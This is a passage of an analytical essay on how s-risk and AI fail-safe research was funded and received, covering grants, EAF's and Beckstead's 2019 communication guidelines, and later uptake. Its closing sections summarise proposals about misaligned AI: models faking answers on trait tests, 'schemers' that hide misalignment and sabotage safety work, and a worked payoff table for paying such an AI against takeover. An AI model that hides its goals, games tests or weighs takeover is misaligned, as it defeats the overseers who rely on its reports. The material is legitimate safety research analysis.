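MIRI's grants come to about $14.6 million. The size of the 2020 grant is uncertain, because *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)*, from the foundation Good Ventures, lists it as $6,243,750. Open Philanthropy may have added money later, as it did with the 2019 grant.

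If MIRI spent the 2017 and 2019 grants evenly, they provided about $2.6 million a year while both were running, roughly five times EAF's half a million. But the support was similar as a share of each organisation's budget. EAF budgeted $994,000 for 2020, so its grant could cover about half of that, less whatever EAF passed on in grants of its own. Open Philanthropy said in *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* that it was aiming to provide about half of MIRI's budget too. Much of the gap in dollars is therefore because MIRI was a bigger organisation.

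Ambivalence was also fairly common. Open Philanthropy made its first grant to MIRI "despite our strong reservations" about the institute's research. It doubted MIRI's approach, found the quality of the results hard to judge, and worried that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement. It changed its mind about the amount after an outstanding machine learning researcher wrote a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. It remained sceptical, but now thought the research had a real chance of being extremely valuable.

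Open Philanthropy didn't mention such a review when it explained the EAF grant. A reviewer would also have had much less to read in 2019, since Oesterheld and Conitzer didn't present their theorems on safe Pareto improvements until 2021. MIRI's example suggests that one respected outsider's opinion of a technical result could be worth millions of dollars, but the 2016 fail-safe proposals contained no such result.

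The difference in category reveals less than it seems to, because a committee for effective-altruism support decided the size of the grant listed under AI risk, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*.

### Later funders

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) asks a panel of "recommenders" to evaluate applications, then advises a few wealthy donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn, on what to give. It recommended money for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), FRI's successor, in at least three rounds.

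| SFF round | Recommended for CLR | Share of the money listed |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | $1,218,000 | about 13% |
| First half of 2023 | $1,327,000 | about 6% |
| 2025 | $200,000 | about 0.6% |

*SFF-2021-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2021) lists the second-largest sum for CLR, after the Long-Term Future Fund. *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) lists a larger sum for CLR than for Redwood Research, an alignment laboratory. These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that mainstream funders ignored people who work on s-risks.

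But the grants don't show that most evaluators were impressed. SFF designed its process to favour applications that at least one recommender is excited about, and warns that the results don't represent the panel's average opinion. One of the six recommenders in 2023 was Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been a research lead at CLR about a year earlier. The announcement doesn't show how he or any other recommender rated CLR.

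CLR received far less in 2025, although the fund had more to give. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists a total of $34.33 million, and about $29 million of that went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). MIRI's share was $1,607,000, though $1,392,000 of that depended on MIRI raising matching donations. CLR got nothing from the main panel, which included Nate Soares of MIRI. CLR's $200,000 came from a second panel and from a formula that averaged all the recommenders' ratings. The main panel recommended only $46,000 for MIRI, so the panel's decision on CLR is poor evidence of hostility to s-risk work.

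CLR's other large supporter, the Center for Emerging Risk Research, had closer ties to CLR. It began in 2019, became Polaris Ventures in 2022 and is now Macroscopic Ventures. It had assets of about $200 million in July 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures*, and gave away around $30 million in 2025, according to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*. In 2021 it gave CLR about $1,240,000. *CLR's Annual Report 2021* warns that without continued support from this funder, CLR "might face serious difficulties" in keeping up its operations. CLR's staff were also advising the funder on its grants, so the money is weak evidence that CLR had persuaded anyone outside their circle.

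Grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many individual alignment researchers, are harder to interpret. Its report *May 2021* (2021) covers 27 grants worth $1,650,795, and the named recipients include neither CLR nor the Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), another s-risk organisation, where Baumann works. Most of the grants were for individuals or small projects, and the report doesn't list applicants. CLR may not have needed to apply, because it was about to receive almost three-quarters as much from SFF as the fund distributed in that round.

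### Budgets and staff

FRI was tiny when its researchers began writing about fail-safe measures. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Transparency*, it spent nothing in 2013, because volunteers did all the work, and $28,422 in 2014. By the end of 2019 EAF was planning for the equivalent of 7.4 full-time employees, and two years later CLR had about 14. A funding shortfall then forced CLR to adopt a much smaller budget for 2023 than for 2022.

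In *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), CLR reported that Jesse Clifton, who wrote its 2019 research agenda, had stepped down as executive director in January. Two people replaced him, and one of them left in August. CLR gave no total for its staff or budget, but asked donors for $400,000 to meet its target for 2026. It hoped to hire one to three researchers for experiments on language models, one researcher for conceptual work and someone to coordinate the s-risk community. The target also included keeping a year's spending in reserve.

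The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS) is smaller still. CRS (2025) put its usual budget at around $125,000 a year and expected to need at least $200,000 for 2026. A reader couldn't understand how seven people lived on an amount that would be one person's salary at some organisations. A co-founder answered that the seven amounted to about five full-time equivalents because many worked part-time, that pay was moderate, and that the co-founder didn't need a regular salary. CRS says in *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025) that individual donors provide all its money.

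One organisation is hiring a handful of people and another employs the equivalent of five, so the two together probably have, at most, a number in the low tens working full-time on s-risks. This estimate supports the claim that few people do this work, but it excludes academics and people at AI companies who work on related problems.

### A shortage of money or of good proposals

Low spending can mean that funders turned away good proposals or that they received few. The records from 2019 fit the second explanation better. At the end of that year, EAF's grant fund, now the CLR Fund, held $600,000 that EAF hadn't managed to give away, partly because it had failed to hire an analyst to help with the grants. EAF also had enough reserves to cover 15 months of expenses.

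The fund had just made six grants worth $221,306 in its first open application round. The largest, $81,503, freed a Cambridge philosopher from teaching for a year to study decision theory. Others went to a master's student in political science and to research on the welfare of wild animals. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) says in its notes on the *CLR Fund* that the animal-welfare project didn't contribute to the fund's main priorities, and that the managers approved it partly because so much money was available. Another team asked for $75,000 to model races to build powerful technologies. It got $20,000 after one reviewer reached a tentatively negative conclusion and another doubted the method.

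None of the six grants paid anyone to develop a fail-safe measure. The fund was friendly to such work and had money left over, so it would presumably have considered a good proposal. There seem to have been too few researchers with suitable projects at that point, though some might still have stayed away because they saw no long-term career in the subject.

Money seems to have mattered more after 2022. CLR had to cut its budget, and its fund became much less active. Since the start of 2025 the fund has made three grants, worth $1,300, $5,000 and £1,200. CLR doesn't publish the applications it rejects, so the fund may have been short of money or of good applications. Newcomers were still interested, and CLR received a record number of applications for its 2025 summer fellowship. It took only four fellows so that it could supervise each of them well and keep its standards high. By then experienced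 supervisors may have been scarcer than money or volunteers.

### How much went to fail-safe research

The budget of a suffering-focused organisation is a poor indicator of spending on fail-safe measures. By 2019 EAF was working mainly on conflict between advanced AI systems. Its research agenda included surrogate goals as one way to bargain peacefully but left out near misses, which Gloor's report had treated as a main reason for fail-safe work. EAF still considered near misses very important but said they were outside the agenda's scope.

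The CLR Fund's 46 grants, which total $1,391,501, £190,655 and €2,500, show the same pattern in more detail. About two-fifths of the money helped people study for degrees. The largest grant, $251,060, went to the University of Michigan in 2021 for Michael Wellman's research on designing and evaluating AI agents that bargain. The fund's managers disagreed about the merit of that line of research before deciding it was "a bet worth taking".

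None of the 46 descriptions mentions a fail-safe measure. Two mention safe Pareto improvements, which generalise surrogate goals. Nathaniel Sauerberg received $15,277 in 2023 to take time off from teaching and study such improvements that rely on cryptographic commitments. Sung En Chiang received £2,000 in 2024 to study the problem of cheating. These two grants make up about 1% of the fund's spending.

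That percentage underestimates support for the idea, because some grants paid for a person's time without naming a project. The fund gave Oesterheld $100,000 for his graduate studies and Anthony DiGiovanni $83,342.53 for his, and both have proved theorems about safe Pareto improvements. Outside the fund, Polaris Ventures committed $3 million in 2021 to a new laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University under Conitzer, Oesterheld's co-author, and a larger sum to the Cooperative AI Foundation. Only part of the laboratory's money counts as support for surrogate goals, because the laboratory has a broader purpose. These records list no funding for backup goals or dummy goals.

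CRS's plans for 2026 consist of research on ethics and s-risks, an introductory fellowship, a book, events and outreach. Its donors therefore aren't funding fail-safe engineering either, though this work could produce people who later design safeguards.

Looking only at suffering-focused organisations also leaves out relevant work elsewhere, such as the research on interruptible AI that Gloor wanted to support. Including that work would show far more money for Gloor's programme than counting only grants that use the word "fail-safe". The omitted work is consistent with the claim that few people worked specifically on s-risks, but not with a claim that nobody was funding anything useful against them.

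Publication counts would be misleading too. CLR said in its 2021 report that it left much of its research unpublished because it thought drawing more attention to s-risks could be harmful. Much of its research on when to intervene against s-risks was still private in 2025.

### Surveys and workshop ratings

Funding for an idea can differ from researchers' opinion of it, and the obvious way to learn their opinion is to ask them. EAF did something like this on a small scale in May 2019 at "Preventing disvalue from AI", a workshop it held near San Francisco. Twenty-one researchers attended, from institutions including DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to EAF, they rated the content 4.3 out of 5 and estimated, on average, that attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done.

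These are good ratings from the audience FRI had wanted to reach. But people who attend a two-and-a-half-day workshop on this subject are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and guests tend to rate their hosts generously. The ratings also cover the whole event, so they don't show whether participants thought a backup goal or a surrogate goal would work.

In September 2018 the CLR Fund gave the research organisation Rethink Priorities $26,000 for two surveys. One would ask effective altruists about population ethics, which concerns how to value lives that may or may not come into existence. The other would ask a representative sample of people about reducing the suffering of wild animals. The fund's managers thought effective altruists would find it easier to cooperate if they knew more about each other's values, and that some might change their priorities after a more open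 discussion. They also thought nobody else was likely to pay for the first survey. The grant record doesn't include the surveys' results.

Answers about population ethics would help explain how much weight people put on preventing suffering, which Christiano and Drescher disagreed about. They wouldn't show what alignment researchers think of fail-safe measures, and neither do the workshop ratings. To find that out, a survey would have to ask a broad sample of those researchers how likely they consider an outcome worse than extinction and how many times worse it would be. It would also have to ask whether they had read any of the proposals, since otherwise someone who had rejected Gloor's ideas would look the same as someone who had never heard of them.

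## The 2019 communication guidelines and the norms of cooperation

In 2019 the two sides set out how they wanted each other to talk about the long-term future. Managers at the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) wrote guidelines for suffering-focused writers. Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy wrote a companion set for people who worried mainly about human extinction, and MIRI was among the organisations that endorsed it. The guidelines show what each side was willing to promise, but they are little evidence of what anyone privately thought of backup goals or surrogate goals.

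EAF was willing to cooperate with people trying to prevent human extinction, though someone who cares only about reducing suffering has no obvious reason to help them. If humanity dies out, it can't spread suffering through space. Brian Tomasik of FRI had been giving reasons to cooperate since 2013.

### Tomasik's case for compromise

In *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, Tomasik (2013) imagined two ideologies racing to control the first artificial general intelligence. Deep ecologists want to preserve nature as it is, including the suffering, while animal welfarists want to reduce suffering in the wild, even if most habitats disappear. Each side has a 50% chance of winning and values winning at 100 and losing at 0, so its expected value is 50.

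The welfarists could instead offer to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with the ones the ecologists care about least, such as insects that bigger animals don't depend on. The ecologists might consider the result about 60% as good as total victory. Each side would then be certain to get about 60% of the value of total victory.

The extra 10 units exist because the two sides care most about different things. Tomasik thought the same was true of space colonisation. He had serious reservations about it but was willing to let others try, and hoped that in return they would consider safeguards against future suffering. A fail-safe measure is a natural request in such a bargain because it matters a great deal to people who fear a bad future and, if it has no side effects, requires little sacrifice from people who hope for a good one.

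Tomasik didn't think a bargain would always be attractive or fair. Each side's share depends roughly on its chance of winning a fight, so a small movement can expect small concessions, and one that expects to grow may do better to wait. Some agents would also prefer to gamble. For example, if an agent's utility rises with the square of the matter it controls, getting half the matter is worth a quarter as much as getting all of it, while a 50% chance of getting all of it is worth half as much.

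Tomasik's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2014) is about everyday dealings between groups. In its example, two clubs that promote rival text editors are preparing for the same fair. If a club helps to organise the fair, each club gets 10 new sign-ups. If it works on its own booth instead, it gets 15 and the other club gets none from its efforts. Each club considers the rival editor harmful and subtracts half a point for every sign-up the rival gets. The table shows the value to one club.

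| | The other club helps the fair | The other club works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
| This club helps the fair | 10 | −2.5 |
| This club works on its booth | 20 | 7.5 |

Working on the booth is better by 10 points whatever the other club does. But if both clubs reason this way, they get 7.5 each instead of 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the usual solution relies on the clubs meeting again next year, when either can stop helping a rival that didn't help this year.

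Tomasik's rule was to help people with other values when it matters a lot to them and requires little sacrifice from you, and to stop if they turn out to be uncooperative. He also cited reputation and the possibility that you will one day agree with the other side. He thought cheating in secret was a bad idea because one slip could ruin your reputation. Caspar Oesterheld added a more unusual argument, that if the multiverse contains many agents who reason as you do but have different values, your being considerate makes it more likely that they are considerate too.

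### Whether alignment work reduces suffering

Cooperation is harder to justify if the other side's work makes things much worse, and Tomasik feared that some alignment work might do so by leading to near misses.

In a 2018 essay on priorities for suffering-focused people, Lukas Gloor weighed this danger against the suffering that alignment could prevent. He argued that a pandemic that kills everyone also stops humans from colonising space, but a misaligned AI that kills everyone would probably colonise space itself. If it didn't care about suffering, it would create suffering minds for even a slight advantage. An AI that did care would run fewer or less detailed simulations and accept slightly less efficient robots.

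How far near misses change the conclusion depends on numbers nobody has. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an unaligned AI causes 10 units of suffering, an aligned one causes 1 and a near miss causes 100. Alignment work turns some unaligned futures into aligned ones and a fraction q of them into near misses. It reduces suffering on average if

100q + 1(1 − q) < 10,

which means if q is below one in eleven. If fail-safe measures halve the suffering in a near miss, the limit rises to nearly one in five. People who disagree slightly about q can therefore disagree about whether alignment research is good or bad, but both have a reason to want the fail-safe.

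Gloor judged that alignment work was roughly neutral or slightly positive for suffering-focused views when researchers ignored the worst failures, and strongly positive when they took care to avoid them. He expected many alignment researchers to take such care anyway, because several layers of protection are sensible when a problem is unfamiliar. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, Baumann likewise called his programme and alignment "complementary, not opposed", and hoped for an AI that was under control and also had precautions against suffering in place.

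Gloor was less enthusiastic about preventing other kinds of extinction. He guessed that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe had an 80–93% chance of only delaying space colonisation, and that preventing all such catastrophes would therefore make colonisation 10–20% more likely. He tentatively thought this would be bad on balance according to suffering-focused views. He still concluded that people with those views should not increase extinction risks, and that work to prevent extinction could be part of a fair compromise because so many other people care about it.

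The same guesses are reasons against sabotage even for someone who ignores other people's values. A catastrophe would most likely leave survivors who rebuild, and Gloor suspected that the second civilisation would be worse than the first. Obstructing alignment research seems no wiser, because people may build powerful AI whether or not they know how to align it. EAF's managers similarly thought that trying to cause extinction or curtail humanity's prospects would very probably fail or backfire, and would plausibly increase suffering.

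### EAF's guidelines for suffering-focused writers

Sabotage was very much on EAF's mind when it began drafting its guidelines in March 2019. Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019), in *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes (shared)*, described three beliefs that they considered dangerous in combination:

- The future will probably contain more bad than good.
- People should always maximise expected value as they see it, even against common-sense rules and the wishes of nearly everyone else.
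- People should take their explicit beliefs literally and look for unconventional ways to act on them.

The NNT combination consists of three beliefs, "negative future", "naive consequentialist unilateralism" and "taking ideas seriously". Someone who holds all three won't necessarily do anything harmful, but is much more likely to. EAF already argued against unilateral action, and it didn't want to discourage taking ideas seriously, which it regarded as central to effective altruism. So it asked writers to do less to promote pessimism about the future.

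This argument is about what readers might do, and it would apply even if the pessimists were right. Vollmer and colleagues wrote that most researchers who focused on reducing suffering expected, on empirical grounds, that the long-term future would be very positive. They thought the best case for s-risk work rested on fairly strong moral assumptions or on how few people did it.

The guidelines' main practical advice was to write about ways of reducing s-risks without discussing how bad the future might be overall. Before publishing, writers should imagine their least sophisticated reader and ask whether that person might conclude that extinction would be good. They could circulate riskier material privately among researchers. Anyone determined to discuss the fundamental questions should go beyond academic norms in presenting the best opposing arguments. Writers should also promote compromise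 between people with different values, and describe suffering graphically only where the point required it, with enough context to prevent rash reactions.

EAF asked writers to put honesty first if it conflicted with cooperation. Writers could mention that a view was widely accepted without accepting it themselves.

The advice barely restricted fail-safe research. Gloor's backup goals and Baumann's tripwires are practical ways to reduce s-risks, which is what EAF wanted people to write about. The advice was much more restrictive for philosophers who wrote about whether the future is worth having.

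EAF said that people who advocated or committed serious violence in the name of doing good were not welcome in the community. It asked readers to report them, though it knew of no actual cases. Beckstead gave the example of robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause, which the rule clearly covers. Stealing a laptop for the same purpose is also wrong, but the rule doesn't cover it because nobody is hurt.

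Vollmer and colleagues listed what EAF hoped to gain in return: regular research retreats with top alignment researchers, better access to large donors and talented people, and advice from senior researchers. They also feared losing access to the most valuable networks and to work on AI alignment if others came to mistrust their community. Fail-safe proposals depended on alignment researchers to read and develop them, so EAF had a strong practical reason to reassure those researchers that it wasn't hoping for their failure. EAF added that many of the rules would be worth following even if nobody reciprocated.

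### Beckstead's guidelines for people concerned with extinction

Beckstead wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks*, last updated in July 2019, for organisations writing about the long-term future. The endorsers were MIRI, Open Philanthropy, the careers service 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, Carl Shulman, and the philosophers Nick Bostrom, William MacAskill and Toby Ord.

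Beckstead asked these writers to acknowledge that humanity might survive into a future with great suffering. He listed failures of AI alignment and conflict between advanced AI systems among the possible causes. He also asked them to avoid implying that concern for the long term is only about extinction, and to point out assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject, such as that future lives will be good on average or that it is very valuable for many happy generations to exist.

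He put one recommendation in bold because it was especially important to EAF: where appropriate, writers should highlight ideas for mitigating astronomical harms, such as "approaches to AI alignment that are optimized for reducing harm". That is close to a description of worst-case AI safety. But the recommendation applied only to writers who were comfortable with it, thought it might help, and followed EAF's guidelines, and only when their audience was open to unusual ideas. A MIRI researcher who wanted to discuss fail-safe measures would therefore have to be as careful about pessimism and graphic descriptions as EAF's own staff.

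Beckstead also wanted honesty to come before cooperation. He wrote that it would be counterproductive if his advice led anyone to "voice support for proposals that you find unpromising" or to cite work that didn't deserve it.

MIRI's endorsement therefore didn't commit its staff to saying anything good about a backup goal or a surrogate goal. If they considered the ideas hopeless, they were not supposed to pretend otherwise under the guidelines. If an endorser later acknowledged that the future might contain terrible suffering, that may have been a courtesy to EAF. Praise for a particular safeguard is better evidence of real interest, but endorsers could say nothing about safeguards without breaking a promise.

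### Knutsson's criticism and the replies

In July 2019 Stefan Torges, one of EAF's two directors, sent both documents to Simon Knutsson, a former FRI researcher who was studying for a doctorate in philosophy in Stockholm. Later that month Knutsson proposed that FRI remove him from its website. In October Knutsson (2019) published a long criticism of effective altruism, much of it about the guidelines.

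Knutsson's first objection was to the secrecy. Neither document was public at the time, and readers were asked to get permission before sharing either one. He thought outsiders couldn't judge a debate properly without knowing that some participants had agreed which ideas to emphasise and which to play down. The suggested reading also included Beckstead's own dissertation and several works by his colleagues.

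The money also bothered Knutsson. Open Philanthropy's grant to EAF came in the same month, and Beckstead had helped to investigate it. Knutsson gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that the grant might not have happened without the guidelines. He said he had also heard, in effect, that he could probably get funding if he followed them.

Knutsson also complained about pressure on research. A journal had just accepted his paper on the "world destruction argument", which challenges the common view that only suffering-focused ethics could require someone to destroy the world. He argued that classical utilitarianism could require killing everyone if happier beings would take their place. Torges asked whether he had considered changing the title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter. In September, EAF's other director, Jonas Vollmer, told Knutsson that he might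 have discouraged someone from posting about the paper on a forum if the post had used the phrase "world destruction". The September version of EAF's guidelines links to the paper in its advice on extinction, apparently as an example of writing that makes destroying the world seem like an option.

Torges had also contacted a professor who was giving a seminar on whether extinction might be good overall. Knutsson didn't know what Torges had said. He wouldn't have minded a warning about inspiring extremists, but he worried that EAF would try to get philosophers to change their conclusions.

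Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether it had made the grant conditional on the guidelines, and whether Beckstead had influenced what EAF wrote. According to Knutsson, its communications officer answered twice that it had nothing to add beyond the public grant page. Knutsson (2019) asked Torges similar questions, and Torges said that he couldn't share more and later that EAF wasn't interested in engaging on the issue. Knutsson summarized the replies because neither man had given him permission to publish them.

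The grant and the guidelines were probably connected in some way, since EAF's own review of 2019 linked them. There is no direct evidence that Open Philanthropy made the guidelines a condition of the grant, and the refusals to answer leave the question open. Knutsson also suspected that Beckstead wanted to suppress ethical views that competed with his own. But Beckstead asked his allies to read suffering-focused work and flag the assumptions it disputes, which is hard to reconcile with that suspicion.

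Most people who commented on Knutsson's essay *Problems in effective altruism and what to do about them* on the Effective Altruism Forum were unimpressed. One wrote that guidelines "to not encourage people to try to end the world seem very reasonable". The same commenter criticised Knutsson for attacking people without first asking for their side, and thought it bad practice to publish confidential correspondence. An anonymous participant defended him at length. Much of the argument was about other accusations in the essay, including a disputed line in a philosopher's CV, so the thread is a poor measure of what people thought about the guidelines.

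EAF accepted part of the criticism. In its review of 2019, it said it should have sought feedback more systematically and published the full guidelines sooner. It made them public at the end of 2019.

### The charge of asymmetry

Once the guidelines were public, a forum reader raised a different problem. The reader had first taken them for a one-sided concession by EAF in return for grants, and thought the deal looked much better after learning about Beckstead's half of it, but still "a bit asymmetric as a trade". People who weigh happiness and suffering equally should already care about futures full of suffering, so they give up little by mentioning them, while suffering-focused writers had to present arguments against their own moral views. The reader asked whether Beckstead's guidelines mentioned negative utilitarianism, or the view that it is bad to create a miserable life but not good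 to create a happy one.

Beckstead named neither, though he did link to FRI's case for suffering-focused ethics.

EAF's representative answered that both documents recommended moral uncertainty and honesty about one's own views, and that balanced arguments would win over more effective altruists than one-sided ones. The representative added that feedback on the guidelines had been largely positive and that EAF would adjust or even drop them if they didn't work. The reader appreciated this but still saw a difference, because EAF's writers were supposed to present moral objections to their position, while Beckstead's were supposed to mention practical concerns.

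The reader had a point. Tomasik himself had warned, in his 2014 essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that it is hard to tell a real concession from something the other side was going to do anyway. Acknowledging that the future might go badly is a fairly easy concession for an alignment researcher. Highlighting harm-reducing approaches to alignment would have been a bigger one, but Beckstead attached several conditions to it. EAF, however, had little bargaining power. It also considered practical work on s-risks more pressing than moral advocacy, so by its own priorities it was giving up something less important for something more important. Someone who thought the main task was to spread suffering-focused ethics could reasonably call the deal a loss.

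The reader also asked whether writers could argue against working on extinction risks, or in favour of voluntary human extinction. EAF's representative thought the first seemed fine, but that the second might inspire riskier content, depending on how a writer framed it.

The reader suggested that there should perhaps be two organisations, one for s-risk research and another to promote suffering-focused ethics. Something like this later happened. CLR concentrated on AI, while the Center for Reducing Suffering took up ethics alongside s-risks. The Center didn't abandon cooperation, and an essay it published on the subject cites both of Tomasik's pieces and a 2020 article by Baumann on common ground.

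### Whether anyone followed the guidelines

EAF planned to reassess the guidelines at the end of 2020. Neither side seems to have published the result, renewed the agreement or withdrawn from it. EAF's s-risk work now continues under another name, and probably nobody still treats the two documents as binding. They were never binding on most people. Knutsson understood that EAF's version applied strictly to its own staff and grantees, and EAF told others that it didn't presume to speak for the whole suffering-focused community. Torges mentioned that the Global Priorities Institute, a sympathetic research centre at Oxford, had reservations about endorsing the guidelines as an academic body.

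There are some signs that Beckstead's side kept its promises. Torges wrote, when he shared the documents with Knutsson, that EAF had already given input on important material at 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk. Beckstead had also invited people to EAF's May research retreat. In its review of the year, EAF pointed to better coverage of s-risks in popular effective-altruist material, including the 80,000 Hours job board. None of this involves an alignment researcher taking up a fail-safe proposal, and some of it happened before Beckstead finished his guidelines. It also all comes from EAF, which had an incentive to present the deal as a success.

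People on EAF's side mostly followed the guidelines. Clifton's 2019 agenda dealt with practical problems, and CLR kept much of its later work private. In his appeal to alignment researchers, Gloor granted that moral views on which s-risks aren't a main priority can be defensible. But Gloor was already writing this way in 2018, and EAF used his essay from that year as a model in its guidelines. In these documents, the group probably wrote down habits it already had and asked others to adopt them.

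The new definition of s-risks also came partly from this effort. EAF announced in its September 2019 guidelines that a narrower definition was coming, so it was already planning to replace the old one when the reader questioned Clifton about it a few months later.

It is harder to tell whether the guidelines suppressed anything, because articles that people decided not to write leave no record. Knutsson's paper appeared despite Torges's question, and he has continued to publish about the ethics of extinction and extreme suffering. But he had a university post and had cut his ties with EAF, whereas the people most likely to have held back were those who needed its money.

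Writers outside the agreement have largely ignored EAF's advice on frightening language, as the later posts about "AI hell" and endless pain show.

Interest in compromise among the people who endorsed Beckstead's guidelines has outlasted the documents. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse ask how close groups with very different moral views could get to the best possible future by trading with one another. Tomasik asked much the same question in 2013. This does not prove EAF's influence, since Ord had published a paper on moral trade in 2015, four years before the guidelines.

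## Which ideas entered mainstream research

An idea counts as having entered mainstream research here if it meets three conditions. First, its mechanism appears in work by people outside the suffering-focused groups. Second, a citation, a grant or a shared researcher connects that work to the earlier proposal. Third, somebody uses the idea to build, train or test AI systems, instead of only recommending it.

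The test requires a connection to exclude coincidences such as Yudkowsky's decoy, which works like a surrogate goal but has no known link to the Foundational Research Institute (FRI). It also requires use, which excludes the lists of suggested projects that are common in AI safety because projects are easier to suggest than to do. The test is better at confirming influence than at ruling it out, because it misses influence through private conversations and because FRI, now the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), leaves much of its research unpublished.

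### Conflict between AI systems

Bargaining and conflict became the main subject of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) after 2019, and other researchers took it up at about the same time. In 2021 and 2022 the CLR Fund gave Samuel Martin $78,165 to connect research on interacting AI systems with possible catastrophes. According to CLR, the fund's managers had in mind the research agendas of Clifton (2019), Critch and Krueger (2020), and Dafoe and colleagues (2020), and thought it was still unclear which failures these agendas were meant to prevent. Because three groups published within about a year, it is hard to credit the topic to CLR.

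The groups are linked through both research and funding. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) includes in *Research*, its catalogue of 140 outputs, a 2021 workshop paper by Clifton, Dafoe and four others about cooperation between AI systems. The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on this subject, received a large commitment from Polaris Ventures, CLR's main supporter at the time. The foundation later gave CLR a grant for research on spite. Much of this money therefore came from people who already agreed with CLR, so it is little evidence of what the rest of the field had come to believe.

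Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements have a clear history, but no one outside the research is known to use them. In its review of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) said it had started drafting policies for AI companies that would make advanced systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements. It planned to turn these policies into practical requests in 2026. CLR has also begun testing existing models for behaviour and reasoning that would interfere with using safe Pareto improvements. It did not name any company that had adopted such a policy, and it was still working out when attempts to promote these improvements might undermine them.

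### Backup plans for misaligned AI

The closest later match to Gloor's original aim is in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024), a list of research projects by Lukas Finnveden. He had joined Open Philanthropy as a research fellow in September 2022, according to its staff profile, *Lukas Finnveden*. One part of the list, "Backup plans for misaligned AI", fits the definition of a fail-safe measure almost exactly. It assumes that people fail both to align AI and to stop anyone from putting misaligned systems in positions of power. Finnveden asked which kinds of misaligned AI would be preferable in that case, and how people might still influence which kind they get.

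Finnveden wanted such an AI to have no spite, meaning it wouldn't value frustrating others for its own sake. He also wanted it to value each additional unit of resources less than the last, because that makes compromise more attractive. Suppose an AI has a 25% chance of seizing everything. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, it will refuse any settlement that gives it less than a quarter. If its utility rises with the square root of the amount, it will accept anything above one-sixteenth. The backup function in Oesterheld's proposal was supposed to be risk-averse for much the same reason.

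It would also help if the AI cared a little about people. Finnveden pointed out that an AI with access to the whole reachable universe could leave humanity the solar system and give up almost nothing.

Finnveden suggested studying how training data, prompts and training methods shape a model's "personality", to find out which traits developers can influence. Spite might be easy to prevent even if willingness to accept correction turns out to be an unnatural property that is very hard to instil. Researchers could compare models trained only on zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is another's loss, with models also trained on games in which everyone can gain.

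Training a model to behave well might not be enough. Developers can't easily recreate the situation that matters, in which people have lost control, and the training might produce a shallow fix that works only in the cases they can test. Finnveden suggested, as a last resort, training several models under different conditions and deploying whichever did best on tests for these traits. He called this a "hail-mary effort", partly because the models might recognise the tests and fake their answers.

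Finnveden's reasons were broader than Gloor's. He wanted misaligned AIs to leave humans, aliens and other AIs better off by their own standards, and he hoped people might get a small utopia. Someone who gives no special priority to suffering can share all these aims. His list still clearly draws on ideas from CLR's circle. It includes surrogate goals, with references to existing work on them, and uses evidential cooperation in large worlds, the fuller version of Oesterheld's argument about considerate agents across the multiverse. The year before, three CLR researchers had published a post on making AIs less spiteful, in which they considered how far people could prevent the worst kinds of misalignment even if they failed to align AI.

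At least two of Finnveden's suggestions have since become research projects, both involving people connected to CLR. Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals in language models, and CLR investigated whether training on constant-sum games makes models spiteful, though it hadn't published the results by its 2025 review. Finnveden also proposed testing whether models would try to keep a surrogate goal while modifying themselves or designing a successor. That test would be directly relevant to Yudkowsky's objection that an AI would delete its surrogate goal, but Oesterheld and colleagues didn't run it.

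A researcher at a mainstream funder took the aim of the fail-safe proposals seriously and cited the earlier work. There is no record of an AI company training a model to fail less badly if it escapes control.

### Deals with AIs that are still weak

Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* (2025) makes a related proposal to pay misaligned AIs that are too weak to take over. A "schemer" is an AI that hides its misalignment and quietly works against its developers. The developer would promise a donation to a foundation that represents the AI's interests, and the AI could direct the money to any harmless use. In return, the AI would demonstrate its misalignment, stop sabotaging safety research and report any security flaws it knew about.

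The post gives an invented example of why both sides might agree.

| What the early AI does | People keep control | The early AI takes over | A later AI takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Sabotages | 50% | 1% | 49% |

Suppose people promise the early AI a share s of the future if they keep control, and both sides value resources in proportion to their amount. The AI gains by cooperating if 0.9s > 0.01, so it needs a little over 1%. People gain if 0.9(1 − s) > 0.5, so they could offer up to about 44%. Any share between those figures would benefit both sides, provided the AI would get nothing it values from a later AI's victory.

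The AI also has to believe the promise. If it sees only a one-in-ten chance that people will pay, the minimum offer rises to about 11%. But an implausibly generous offer may look like a trick, according to the post. The main reason for involving a foundation is that AIs can't enforce contracts in court. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* adds that the obstacles roughly multiply, so a deal that is very weak in one respect will probably fail even if it is strong in the others.

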